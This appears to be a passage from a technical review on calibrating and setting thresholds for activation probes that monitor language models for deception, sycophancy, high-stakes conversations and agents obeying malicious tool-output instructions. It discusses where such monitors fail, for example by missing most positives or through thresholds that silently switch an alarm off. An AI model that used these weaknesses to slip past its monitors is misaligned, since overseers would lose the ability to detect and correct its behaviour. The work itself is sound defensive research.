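When half of the calibration examples are positive, the middle term is zero, so the calibrated log odds equal the log-likelihood ratio. The table shows the correction for a score with a likelihood ratio of 90, such as a score of 3 from probe A, and for a score with a likelihood ratio of 9.

| Base rate | Probability, likelihood ratio 90 | Probability, likelihood ratio 9 |
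|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 48% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

Developers usually train logistic probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the probabilities these probes return are at best correct for a concept that occurs in half of inputs. The rarer the concept is, the more a given output overstates its probability. If deception occurs in 1% of conversations and sycophancy in 20%, an output of 90% should be 8.3% for deception and 69% for sycophancy.

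A developer who would rather not change the scores can instead set each concept's threshold to one minus its base rate. At a base rate of 1%, a concept is more likely present than not when the balanced probe returns more than 99%. At a base rate of 20%, the threshold is 80%.

Fitting the map on a random sample of real inputs requires no correction. But at a base rate of 1%, 1,000 random inputs contain only about ten positives, so it is usually more practical to collect positives separately and correct afterwards.

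The correction magnifies errors in the map. With 100 calibration examples, the likelihood ratio for A's score of 3 typically fell between 29 and 280. This range hardly matters when the classes are equally common, because the probability is then between 97% and 99.6%. At a base rate of 1%, the probability could be anywhere from 23% to 74%. Isotonic regression is worse in this respect because it can give a probability of 100%, which means infinite odds and stays at 100% for any base rate above zero. A score of 2.3 from probe A could then be reported as certain when the correct probability is about 10%.

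The new base rate is often unknown too. One way to estimate it is from the share of inputs that score above some threshold:

base rate = (share above threshold − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If probe A has an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 91.2% at some threshold, and 5.86% of inputs exceed it, the estimated prevalence of the concept is 1%. But if the true FPR on those inputs is 5.5%, the correct prevalence is about 0.4%. When a concept is rare, nearly all the flagged inputs are false alarms, so a small error in the FPR causes a large relative error in the estimate.

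All of this assumes that only the mix of positives and negatives has changed. If the positives or negatives come from a new domain or language, their scores may shift, and the map from scores to probabilities can be wrong whatever the base rate.

### Measuring calibration error

To check a set of probabilities, we can group them and compare each group's average with how often the event occurred. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts published in 1920. Of 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, rain followed 8, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps:

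ECE = Σ (share of inputs in group) × |observed frequency − average probability|

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how many groups one uses. It also doesn't measure ranking, since a probe that returns the base rate for every input has an ECE of zero. For a rare concept, ECE gives little weight to the high scores, which matter most. If 1,000 of 100,000 inputs get high probabilities that are each 40 percentage points too high, they add only 0.004 to the ECE.

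The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. Unlike ECE, the Brier score measures both how accurate the probabilities are and how well they separate positives from negatives, and it can be split into a part for each.

Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 90% to 100 inputs, 70 of them positive, and 10% to another 100, 10 of them positive. The ECE is 0.1 and the Brier score is 0.17. If a calibration map changes the 90% to 70%, the ECE falls to zero but the Brier score falls only to 0.15. The difference of 0.02 is the calibration loss. The remaining 0.15 is the refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probability to positives and negatives, and no calibration map can remove it.

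Both measures can mislead if a developer calculates them for all concepts together. Suppose a deception probe and a sycophancy probe each give a probability of 60% to every one of 100 inputs, and deception is present in 40 of the first probe's inputs while sycophancy is present in 80 of the second's. The relevant concept is present in 60% of the 200 inputs, so the pooled ECE is zero, but each probe's own ECE is 0.2.

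Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this effect on real data, with datasets in place of concepts. They measured language models' confidence in their answers on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, for instance by how often a model repeated an answer over five attempts. After they fitted one calibration map to all the datasets together, the ECE was between 0.04 and 0.09 on the pooled data but between 0.14 and 0.18 within individual datasets. The within-dataset error is the relevant one for a monitor that tracks a single concept. The confidence scores came from the models' outputs rather than from probes, but the arithmetic is the same for probe scores.

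### Calibrating real probes

Shi and colleagues also trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict whether an answer from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, was correct. Both used the activations from the model's middle layer at the last token of the answer.

| Probe | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | Brier score before | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
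| Linear | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural network | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

Platt scaling cut the ECE by half for the linear probe and by more than two thirds for the network, but it cut each Brier score by less than half. After scaling, the network had a lower ECE but a higher Brier score than the linear probe, so it was better calibrated but worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. A developer who chose between the two on ECE alone would probably pick the worse probe.

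Shi and colleagues then used the probabilities to decide whether to trust the model's answer or a human's. On two datasets, the network's calibrated confidence was below the human confidence for every question, so the system never chose the model's answer, even though average ECE had improved.

"Correctness" is an unusual concept because it concerns the relation between an answer and the world. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied more typical concepts: six emotions, six genres and six arbitrary topics, including animals and magic. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short synthetic stories one sentence at a time, and after each sentence asked it to rate the story from 0 to 10 on a concept, such as how happy the story was. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the model's probability for it, and divided by 10. Linear probes then predicted these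 ratings from the model's activations as it read the story without the question.

The probes were fairly accurate, with a typical error of 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary topics, but a plot of predictions against ratings showed a systematic bias. Isotonic regression, fitted on 2,500 training stories, removed most of this bias on separate test stories. This is good evidence that a fixed map can correct probes for ordinary concepts when the new texts resemble the training stories. However, Bigelow and colleagues show the improvement only in a plot and do not report a calibration error.

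Their calibrated scores also have a different meaning. A score of 0.7 for happiness predicts that the model would rate the story's happiness at about 7 out of 10, not that the story has a 70% probability of being happy. Since the model rates every emotion on the same scale, the scores for happiness and sadness can be compared as the model's own judgements of strength, which are closer to what a dashboard needs than probabilities.

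The high-stakes probes described earlier ranked conversations well but were poorly calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues' main probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 across six evaluation datasets, but the share of high-stakes conversations was mostly higher than the probability the probe returned. Calibration was worst on the mental-health and medical datasets. The medical dataset had only 86 test examples, too few to fill the groups properly. On the mental-health dataset, the AUROC was also low, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the probes had not learned what high stakes meant there.

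The training examples were synthetic and most of the evaluation data came from real use, so part of the error may come from the change in inputs. The labels came from GPT-4o, which rated the stakes of each conversation. McKenzie and colleagues discarded the conversations it rated as ambiguous, which makes the probe's intermediate probabilities hard to judge.

Probes that underestimate stakes on these test sets may still overestimate them in use, because half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes and the share in real use may be much lower. Suppose the probe returns 40% for a group of test conversations in which 60% are high-stakes. The likelihood ratio for that group is 1.5. If only 5% of real conversations were high-stakes, the correct probability would be about 7%, so the probe's 40% would be far too high.

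In a post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues say that poor calibration need not be a problem when a probe only selects conversations for further checks, but that developers would need to correct it before the score affected users directly.

### One cut-off for six text encoders

Tacheny's study of text encoders provides the clearest measurement of how calibration affects a shared threshold, though it compares encoders rather than concepts. An encoder turns a sentence into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors is used to measure how similar the sentences are. Search engines and similar systems often treat two texts as equivalent when the cosine reaches a fixed value such as 0.8.

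Tacheny tested six widely used encoders on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The encoders ranked pairs about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with the human ratings. For each encoder, Tacheny fitted all three kinds of map on 5,749 pairs and tested them on 1,379 others. Precision in the table is the share of accepted pairs with a rescaled human rating of at least 0.8.

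| Encoder | Pairs with a raw cosine of at least 0.8 | Precision, raw | Precision, Platt scaling | Precision, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% | 80.6% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% | 78.9% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

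People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8. A raw cut-off of 0.8 was too strict for one encoder and accepted most of the collection for two others. After calibration, the same cut-off gave a precision between 78.9% and 85.9% for every encoder and map, including beta calibration. The ECE fell from as high as 0.359 to between 0.013 and 0.039. The ties from isotonic regression changed the rank correlations by at most 0.0007.

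The maps differed only at the top of the scale. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a Platt curve has a maximum output, which was below 0.9 in this study. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have accepted no pairs. Probe scores based on cosine similarity have the same ceiling, which could silently disable an alarm with a strict threshold.

Calibration also reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to less than 0.08. The gap can't fall to zero because, in 8 to 15% of comparisons, two encoders ranked two pairs in opposite orders, and an increasing map can't change the order of an encoder's scores.

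Concept probes are harder to compare than the six encoders. The encoders measured the same property on the same pairs about equally well, so they differed mostly in scale. Concepts can also differ in how well their probes separate positives from negatives. With perfect calibration and equal numbers of positives and negatives, a threshold of 80% gives probe A a precision of 97% and a TPR of 85%, while probe C has a precision of 86% and a TPR of only 19%. Perfect calibration doesn't equalize false-positive rates either. At a threshold of 50%, which lies midway between the class means, C has a much higher false-positive rate than A.

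Tacheny's calibrated scores, like those of Bigelow and colleagues, predict people's ratings. A score of 0.8 means that people would rate such a pair of sentences 0.8 on average, not that the sentences have an 80% chance of being equivalent.

### When equal probabilities deserve different trust

A calibration map receives only the score, so two activations with the same score get the same probability, even if one resembles hundreds of training examples and the other resembles none. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) presents a probe that distinguishes these cases.

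A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Wang and colleagues use it to represent many possible classifiers for a concept at once, weighted by how well they fit the labelled examples. For a new activation, each classifier gives a probability, so the result is a whole distribution of probabilities. A labelled example has more influence on activations that make a small angle with it. The probe reports three numbers:

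- the judged probability, which is the average of the distribution
- "episteme", which is high when the distribution is narrow, meaning that the examples largely settle what the probability is
- "alea", the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew the right classifier, which is high when the concept itself is ambiguous for this input

A judged probability of 50% can arise in two ways. A simplified calculation shows the difference. It uses the settings from the paper's experiments but counts each nearby example in full.

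| Labelled examples near the activation | Judged probability | Standard deviation of the distribution | Alea (maximum 0.69) | Judged probability after one more positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.46 | 0.13 | 98% |
| One positive and one negative | 50% | 0.15 | 0.65 | 66% |

In the first row, the probe is built on the assumption that most inputs clearly contain a concept or clearly don't, but there is no evidence yet about which is true of this input. A single new example is therefore nearly enough to decide it. In the second row, similar inputs have had opposite labels, so the probe models the concept as ambiguous and one more example changes less. A developer could reduce the first kind of uncertainty by labelling more texts, but reducing the second may require a better definition of the concept.

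Wang and colleagues give the example of asking whether an olive is a fruit. About 60% of people say yes, and seeing more olives would not settle the disagreement. But if someone shows you an olive in a martini glass and calls it a "blicket", you might be unsure whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket, because you have seen only one example. Their probe gave "fruit" a probability of 57% with high episteme and "blicket" a probability of 91% with low episteme, so the higher probability was less trustworthy.

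They tested the method on pictures of coloured shapes, randomly relabelling some of the positives as negatives so that they knew the right probability. When that probability was 50%, the Gaussian process probe's probabilities clustered around 50% as its episteme rose. The comparison method, a set of 100 logistic probes trained on random resamples of the examples, gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples. On ordinary classification, the new probe ranked examples about as well as a linear probe, as measured by AUROC, so its advantage was in its uncertainty estimates.

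All the experiments used image models. Wang and colleagues also showed that low episteme can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but they tested this on random noise, which is much easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a conversation on a new subject. A low episteme would be a good reason to distrust a probability, but a high one is weaker evidence that the probability is right, because a text can produce activations similar to those of the training examples and still differ from them in the respect that matters.

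## Setting each concept's threshold by its false-alarm rate

Limiting false alarms requires only negative examples, whereas estimating correct probabilities also requires positive ones. For each concept, the developer scores a calibration set of negatives and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of them score above it. With 1,000 negatives and a permitted false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten above it.

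This quantile method uses only the order of the negatives' scores, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve or share a scale across concepts. It also works when the tails are heavy, but the threshold may have to be much higher. In the heavy-tailed version of probe A, a standardised threshold of 3 gave an FPR of 0.93%. To bring the rate down to the 0.13% that a bell curve predicts, the quantile method would raise the threshold from a raw score of 4.4 to 9.6. Positives score 3 on average, so the probe would detect almost none of them.

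A developer can also replace each score with its tail share:

tail share = (1 + number of negatives that score at least as high) / (1 + number of negatives)

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. Adding one to both counts treats the new input as one of the negatives, so the share is never zero. With 99 negatives, the smallest possible value is 1%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that the values for different inputs depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set. If the negatives in that set score low, every new input looks more unusual than it is. This dependence makes some ways of combining the values invalid, such as Fisher's test, which adds up their logarithms.

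Tail shares put all concepts on one scale of unusualness, but they don't show how many positives a probe catches. At a tail share of 1%, probe A catches 75% of its positives and the weaker probe C catches 9%. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with real monitors in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. They had Mistral-7B solve mathematics problems and tried to flag the wrong solutions, using either a model trained to judge each step or Mistral's own confidence in its tokens. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the trained judge caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while token confidence caught about half.

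### Thresholds tuned for F1

Many studies instead choose each concept's threshold to maximise F1, which combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct. This uses positives as well as negatives, and it gives different concepts different false-positive rates. In the normal-score model, the best thresholds for probes A and C have these rates:

| Share of positives in the tuning data | FPR, probe A | FPR, probe C |
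|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 53% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 13% |

Tuning a threshold to maximize F1 gives a weak probe a low threshold, because missed positives lower F1 more than the extra false alarms do. If half the examples are positive, flagging every input gives an F1 of 67%. The threshold also depends on how common the concept is in the tuning data, so two equally good probes for different concepts can end up with different false-positive rates.

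Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, tuned thresholds this way for concepts in images and text, such as "car" and "joy". They scored every token, which for an image is a small patch, and took the highest score in each image or text. For each concept, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data. With linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, this gave an F1 of 0.83 on a collection of everyday photographs, compared with 0.69 for the next-best method, asking the model directly. On emotions in Reddit comments, it gave 0.45, compared with 0.35 for a probe on the average activation.

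The highest score works well because most of a concept's tokens are hard to tell from other tokens. On a dataset of surfaces and materials, at most about 40% of the tokens showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues then tried thresholds that let through different shares of the concept's own tokens. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5 to 10% of these tokens exceeded the threshold. Lower thresholds let through more of them, but also too many tokens from inputs without the concept.

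Their explanation is that some attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, both read and write along a concept's direction. In the right conditions, these heads widen the gaps among high-scoring tokens faster than the gaps among other tokens.

Goldberg and colleagues also tried one setting for all concepts, placing each threshold so that 10% of the concept's positive tokens scored above it. This beat the best alternative method on seven of eight datasets and came within 0.024 of the tuned F1 on five. On student essays, its F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.64 after tuning. The setting fixes the share of positive tokens above the threshold, but the share of negative tokens above it, which is the false-alarm rate, can still differ between concepts.

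Setting the threshold at a quantile of negative token scores does not control the FPR for whole texts. Suppose 2% of negative tokens exceed the threshold and tokens are independent. A negative text of 200 tokens then has a 98% chance of containing at least one token above the threshold. A developer who scores each text by its highest-scoring token therefore needs to score the negative calibration texts the same way and set the threshold at a quantile of those text scores.

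### How many negatives a guarantee needs

A quantile from a finite calibration set is only an estimate. Suppose a developer has 100 negatives and sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score, so that exactly 5% lie above it. The true FPR will exceed 5% for about 62% of such calibration sets. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrated this failure in simulations and proposed a stricter rule.

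To derive the rule, let α be the permitted FPR and m the number of independent negatives. Each negative has a probability α of falling in the top α of the true distribution, whatever its shape. The r-th highest score is too low a threshold only if fewer than r negatives fall there. The probability of this is

Σ (m choose j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure. The developer chooses δ, the acceptable risk that the true FPR is above α. They then calculate this risk for a threshold at each ranked negative score and use the lowest threshold whose risk is no more than δ. With 100 negatives and both α and δ set to 5%, this is the second-highest score, which has a risk of 3.7%, compared with 11.8% for the third-highest.

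If even the highest score is too risky, the developer can't guarantee any finite threshold. The probability for the highest score is (1 − α)ᵐ, so *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the minimum number of negatives as

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Promised FPR | Negatives needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Using only the minimum number of negatives lowers the detection rate. With 59 negatives and a promised FPR of 5%, the threshold is the highest score, and the true FPR averages only 1.7%. Probe A's TPR is then typically 77%. With 1,000 negatives, the threshold is the 39th-highest score, the true FPR averages 3.9%, and the TPR is about 89%. If the developer knew the distribution exactly, the TPR would be 91%.

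A weaker guarantee, that the FPR will be at most 5% on average over calibration sets, needs only 19 negatives, with the threshold set at their highest score. But 38% of calibration sets of that size give a true FPR above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues tested both guarantees on mathematics problems and two collections of harmful conversations. Both kinds of threshold kept false alarms within their limits, and thresholds with the weaker guarantee detected more failures on the mathematics problems. The only monitor that exceeded its limit was a more complicated one that estimates a separate distribution of scores for each step of an answer.

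Both guarantees assume that the calibration negatives come from the same distribution as the negatives encountered in use. The stronger one also assumes that they are independent, so a hundred activations from one conversation can't be counted as a hundred independent negatives.

### Four probes with locked thresholds

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested how probes perform when their thresholds have to meet the stronger guarantee. For each of four tasks, Gao trained the probes, set thresholds for FPRs of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence on separate negatives, and then applied them unchanged to test data:

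- High-stakes conversations uses the data from McKenzie and colleagues' study.
- Refusals asks whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it has written any of its response.
- AgentDojo tests whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in the output of a tool. The probe reads the agent's activations just after it has received that output.
- ST-WebAgentBench tests whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task. The probe reads its activations before each action.

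The table gives results for probes that use only activations.

| Task | Calibration negatives | AUROC | FPR / TPR, threshold for 5% | FPR / TPR, threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

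The high-stakes probe ranked examples slightly better than the refusal probe but detected far fewer positives at the 5% threshold. Much of this gap in detection comes from its small calibration set. With only 69 negatives, the threshold had to be the highest score among them, and the FPR on test data was only 1%. In the normal-score model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.945 has a TPR of 47% at that FPR, close to the 50% that Gao found, and would have a TPR of 73% at an FPR of 5%.

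More negatives would therefore probably help the high-stakes probe. For refusals, Gao moved more of the data into the calibration set, but this didn't raise detection to the 80% target. None of the probes reached that target at either threshold.

Activations still improved detection. At the 5% threshold, monitors that used only text detected 38% of high-stakes conversations and 61% of refusals. Monitors that combined text and activations detected 64% of high-stakes conversations, with an AUROC of 0.957, and 72% of refusals. Activations alone also detected 72% of refusals.

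Gao also showed that detection can improve even when AUROC falls. Training the refusal monitor specifically for FPRs below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is only suggestive, since Gao had already seen the test results, and training it for FPRs below 5% cut the TPR at the 5% threshold from 72% to 57%.

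On AgentDojo, the guarantee failed for the 10% threshold. The calibration negatives implied, with 95% confidence, that the FPR would be at most 8.9%, but 14 of the 75 test negatives (18.7%) raised an alarm. If the calibration and test negatives had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more alarms would have been only 0.17%. So the likely cause is a difference between the two sets of tasks, which a larger calibration set of the same kind would not fix. With only 75 test negatives, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR is wide, from 10.6% to 29.3%.

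Another AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts at a task. Of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the malicious instructions, it detected none at the 5% threshold and four at the 10% threshold. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases, so he considers the AgentDojo data insufficient. FPRs also varied by task. One text-based monitor had an FPR of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving Slack.

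ST-WebAgentBench had too few independent negatives to set either threshold. Each of its 23 negatives was a group of browser sessions based on the same task template, so counting every action as a separate negative would have greatly overstated the evidence. Using the highest of the 23 scores as the threshold anyway would have left a 9% risk of an FPR above 10% and a 31% risk of one above 5%. Gao's procedure instead sets no threshold and raises no alarms. This gives an FPR of zero, but Gao doesn't count it as a success because the monitor is off.

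### How false alarms add up

Each extra token, attempt or concept is another chance of a false alarm. If a negative input has n independent chances, each with probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao also gives limits that hold however the alarms are related. The total is lowest if all the alarms occur on the same inputs, when it equals p. It is highest if the alarms overlap as little as possible, when it equals the smaller of np and 100%.

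| Chances | Probability for each | Total if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts | 5% | 40% | 5% to 50% |
| 50 concepts | 1% | 39% | 1% to 50% |

When concepts' scores are positively correlated, false alarms affect fewer texts, but the average number of alarms stays the same. With 50 concepts at 1% each, 1,000 negative texts produce 500 false alarms on average. If the concepts are independent, about 395 texts are flagged. If their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, about 170 are flagged, and with a correlation of 0.9, about 50. Correlation therefore reduces the work when a reviewer reads each flagged text once, however many alarms it raised, but helps much less when each alarm needs a separate investigation.

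A developer can keep the total FPR below 1%, however the concepts' false alarms are correlated, by giving each of the 50 concepts an FPR of 0.02%. This takes about 15,000 negatives per concept for 95% confidence in each threshold, or about 34,500 for 95% confidence that all 50 are right. The same texts can be used for every concept if they contain none of the 50. The stricter thresholds also miss more positives. When the FPR falls from 1% to 0.02%, the TPR falls from 75% to 29% for probe A and from 9% to 0.6% for probe C.

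Calibrating the combined alarm takes far fewer texts. The developer standardises each concept's scores, using values fixed in advance on other texts, and records the highest standardised score for each of 299 new texts that contain none of the concepts. Setting the threshold at the highest of these 299 values keeps the total FPR below 1% with 95% confidence and accounts for any correlation between the concepts' scores. However, a concept with heavy-tailed scores could cause most of the false alarms.

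The same approach works for repeated attempts. In AgentDojo, Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one case and set the threshold on the highest score among the safe attempts, which made it stricter. One or more false alarms within a case counted once against the limit. When Gao varied the number of attempts, a text-based monitor's TPR at the 5% threshold fell from 36% with one attempt to 5% with ten. The mix of cases also changed, so the stricter threshold may not account for the whole drop.

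Schirmer and colleagues similarly count a whole answer as one false alarm if any step triggers the monitor. The right unit depends on what the alarm does. If it stops a task, the relevant FPR is the share of safe tasks stopped rather than the share of safe steps flagged.

### Rules over several concepts

Rules complicate this further because a false alarm may occur only when several detectors are wrong at once. For example, GAVEL, the rule-based system from Rozenfeld and colleagues, uses 23 "cognitive elements", which include instructions to the user (such as to click a link), tasks (such as creating content), behaviours (such as making threats) and topics (such as taxation).

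To train a detector for these elements, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write short examples of each. They then asked the model they wanted to monitor to revise each example while thinking about the element, and recorded the outputs of its attention layers. A small neural network takes these outputs five tokens at a time and returns 23 probabilities. Because several elements can be present at once (the detector is multi-label), the probabilities need not add up to 1.

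Each training example was labeled with only one element and served as a negative for the others, so the detector needed no ordinary text in training. As a result, a probability of 0.5 may be more unusual in ordinary text for some elements than for others, so the choice of thresholds matters.

An element counts as present if its probability exceeds its threshold anywhere in a chosen stretch of text, usually the whole conversation. Rules then combine the elements with AND and OR:

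| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content AND (telling the user to click OR telling the user to provide something OR personal information) |
| SQL injection, an attack on databases | Writing a database query AND incorrect query syntax |
| Tax-authority scam | Making threats AND taxation |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial AND (emotional engagement OR posing as a human OR sycophantic) |

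Rozenfeld and colleagues set the thresholds by balancing TPR against FPR on 50 held-out conversations for each of nine kinds of misuse and 20 checked dialogues for each element. The FPR may still differ between elements.

GAVEL's rules were tested on Mistral-7B with 100 conversations for each of nine kinds of misuse and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. Every rule had an AUROC of at least 0.98 and an FPR of at most 2%. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse had an average FPR of 7%, and its FPR for phishing was 35%. GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL when it judged the text of the conversations. But when harmless chatter diluted the harmful content, GPT-4 detected between 0 and 55% of cases, depending on the kind of misuse, while GAVEL detected at least 86%.

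These are strong results, but language models wrote both the training examples and the test conversations. The false-positive rates (FPRs) also varied between tests. In an experiment on which activations to use, the rule for online-shopping scams had an FPR of 14%, compared with zero in the main results. The FPR was 8.8% on one collection of ordinary conversations and 0.8% on another. A version with automatically written rules detected 76 to 98% of cases in outside datasets, but without the corresponding FPRs, we can't tell how well it separates harmful from harmless text.

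One badly scaled element can cause most of the phishing rule's false alarms. Suppose each detector has an FPR of 1% per conversation and their errors are independent. Someone who asks for help with an ordinary newsletter is creating content, so the first condition holds. The rule then raises a false alarm if any of the other three detectors is wrong, which happens 3% of the time. If the "personal information" scores run too high and that detector has an FPR of 30%, the rule's FPR on newsletters rises to 31%. Nearly all of these false alarms come from the "personal information" detector, so improving the other two would hardly change the total.

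When a rule joins detectors with AND, one detector whose scores run too low can disable the whole rule. If "creating content" exceeds its threshold in only 5% of the conversations that contain it, the rule can catch no more than 5% of phishing attempts, however good the other detectors are. If its scores always exceed the threshold, the condition has no effect, and the rule will flag a conversation in which the model only tells someone to click a link.

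Setting every threshold at the same FPR stops one element from dominating an OR rule, but an AND rule can still detect too few texts. Suppose probes A and C each have an FPR of 5%, with TPRs of 91% and 26%, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires both probes to fire then detects only 24% of the texts that contain both concepts. The developer could allow more false alarms for C and fewer for A, but this makes sense only if the aim is to control the errors of the whole rule rather than those of each element.

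Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score for AND rules, the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities. For two elements, this is the square root of the product of their probabilities. They chose it because a low probability for any required element should lower the score. How much the score drops depends on the scale of that element's probabilities. For example, one detector might return 0.999 when its element is present and 0.001 when it is absent, while another returns 0.7 and 0.3.

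| Elements present | Rule score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.84 |
| Only the first | 0.55 |
| Only the second | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the rule raises an alarm whenever the first element is present, even if the second is absent. The second detector separates its two cases perfectly, but its probabilities are too close together to affect the decision. A developer could raise the threshold to 0.7 after checking the rule's scores on harmless conversations that contain only the first element. Conversations with neither element would not reveal the problem, because they would all score about 0.02.

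## Moving a threshold from one concept to another

Setting a threshold for each concept requires held-out negatives for that concept, so a developer with fifty probes may want to reuse a threshold that already works. They could reuse only the number, for example by applying the deception probe's threshold to the sycophancy probe's scores. Or they could reuse the whole probe, both direction and threshold, to detect a related concept.

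### Carrying only the number

If two probes' scores are on different scales, even a carefully chosen threshold won't suit both. In the earlier example, probe A's negatives have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while probe B's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A developer pools equal numbers of negatives from both and finds that 5% of the pool exceeds a threshold of 4.56.

| | Shared threshold of 4.56 | Separate thresholds of 1.645 and 5.29 |
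|---|---|---|
| FPR, probe A | 0.0003% | 5% |
| FPR, probe B | 10% | 5% |
| TPR, probe A | 6% | 91% |
| TPR, probe B | 96% | 91% |

The average FPR is 5% either way, but with the shared threshold, nearly all the false alarms come from B, and A misses 94% of its positives. Gao likewise points out that a limit on the overall FPR doesn't limit the FPR in each group of tasks, such as tasks involving Slack.

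No published experiment seems to compare one shared threshold with separate thresholds on the same language-model concept probes. Developers of systems with many concepts usually set separate thresholds from the start, as Rozenfeld and colleagues did for their 23 cognitive elements. *ActivationReasoning* (2025), which applies logical rules to concept activations, also gives each concept its own threshold and uses a shared default of zero only when there are no labels. Goldberg and colleagues tried a single setting for all concepts, but it still gave each concept a different threshold.

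*SPARLING* (2023) comes closest to directly comparing separate thresholds with a shared one. It studies channels inside a specially trained network, where each channel is meant to be active only where a particular pattern, such as one digit, occurs. In the standard version, each channel has its own threshold, set so that the same small share of its values is active. A variant uses one threshold for all channels and fixes only the average share. The variant confused patterns with one another substantially more often and made more errors in its final output, but it had fewer false positives. Some of its channels represented several digits. The network learned its channels with the thresholds in place, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed only the thresholds on finished probes.

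Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, provide less direct evidence. Their system, CAM-Steer, estimates how strongly a prompt involves each of seven categories of harm, then adjusts the model's activations to encourage a safe response. For each category, it calculates a margin, which is the activation's cosine similarity to the average unsafe example minus its similarity to the average safe one. It then rescales the margin:

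risk = (margin − a) / (b − a), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here a is a high quantile of the margins of that category's safe examples, and b is a quantile of the margins of its unsafe ones. The system ignores any category whose margin is below a, so each category in effect has its own threshold.

When the researchers replaced this score with plain similarity to the average unsafe example, the share of harmful prompts that received a safe response fell from 93.8% to 88.1% for Qwen3-8B, from 92.7% to 88.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 97.5% to 96.9% for Gemma-2-9B. This change removed both the comparison with safe examples and the rescaling for each category, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

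The clearest measurement still comes from Tacheny's study of text encoders, in which a raw cut-off of 0.8 accepted from 17.5% to 84.5% of the same sentence pairs, depending on the encoder.

### Carrying the probe and its threshold

There is much better evidence about moving a whole probe. Sadhu and colleagues, who compared whitening methods on 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, also tested moving probes between those areas. They used Llama-3.2-1B and treated violations as positives. They divided each area's examples into four parts, one each for building a difference-in-means direction, choosing a layer, setting a threshold and testing the result. They then tried each area's probe and threshold on the other 19 areas, for a total of 380 ordered pairs.

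| Measure | Same area | Another area |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average, at least 0.79 for every pair |
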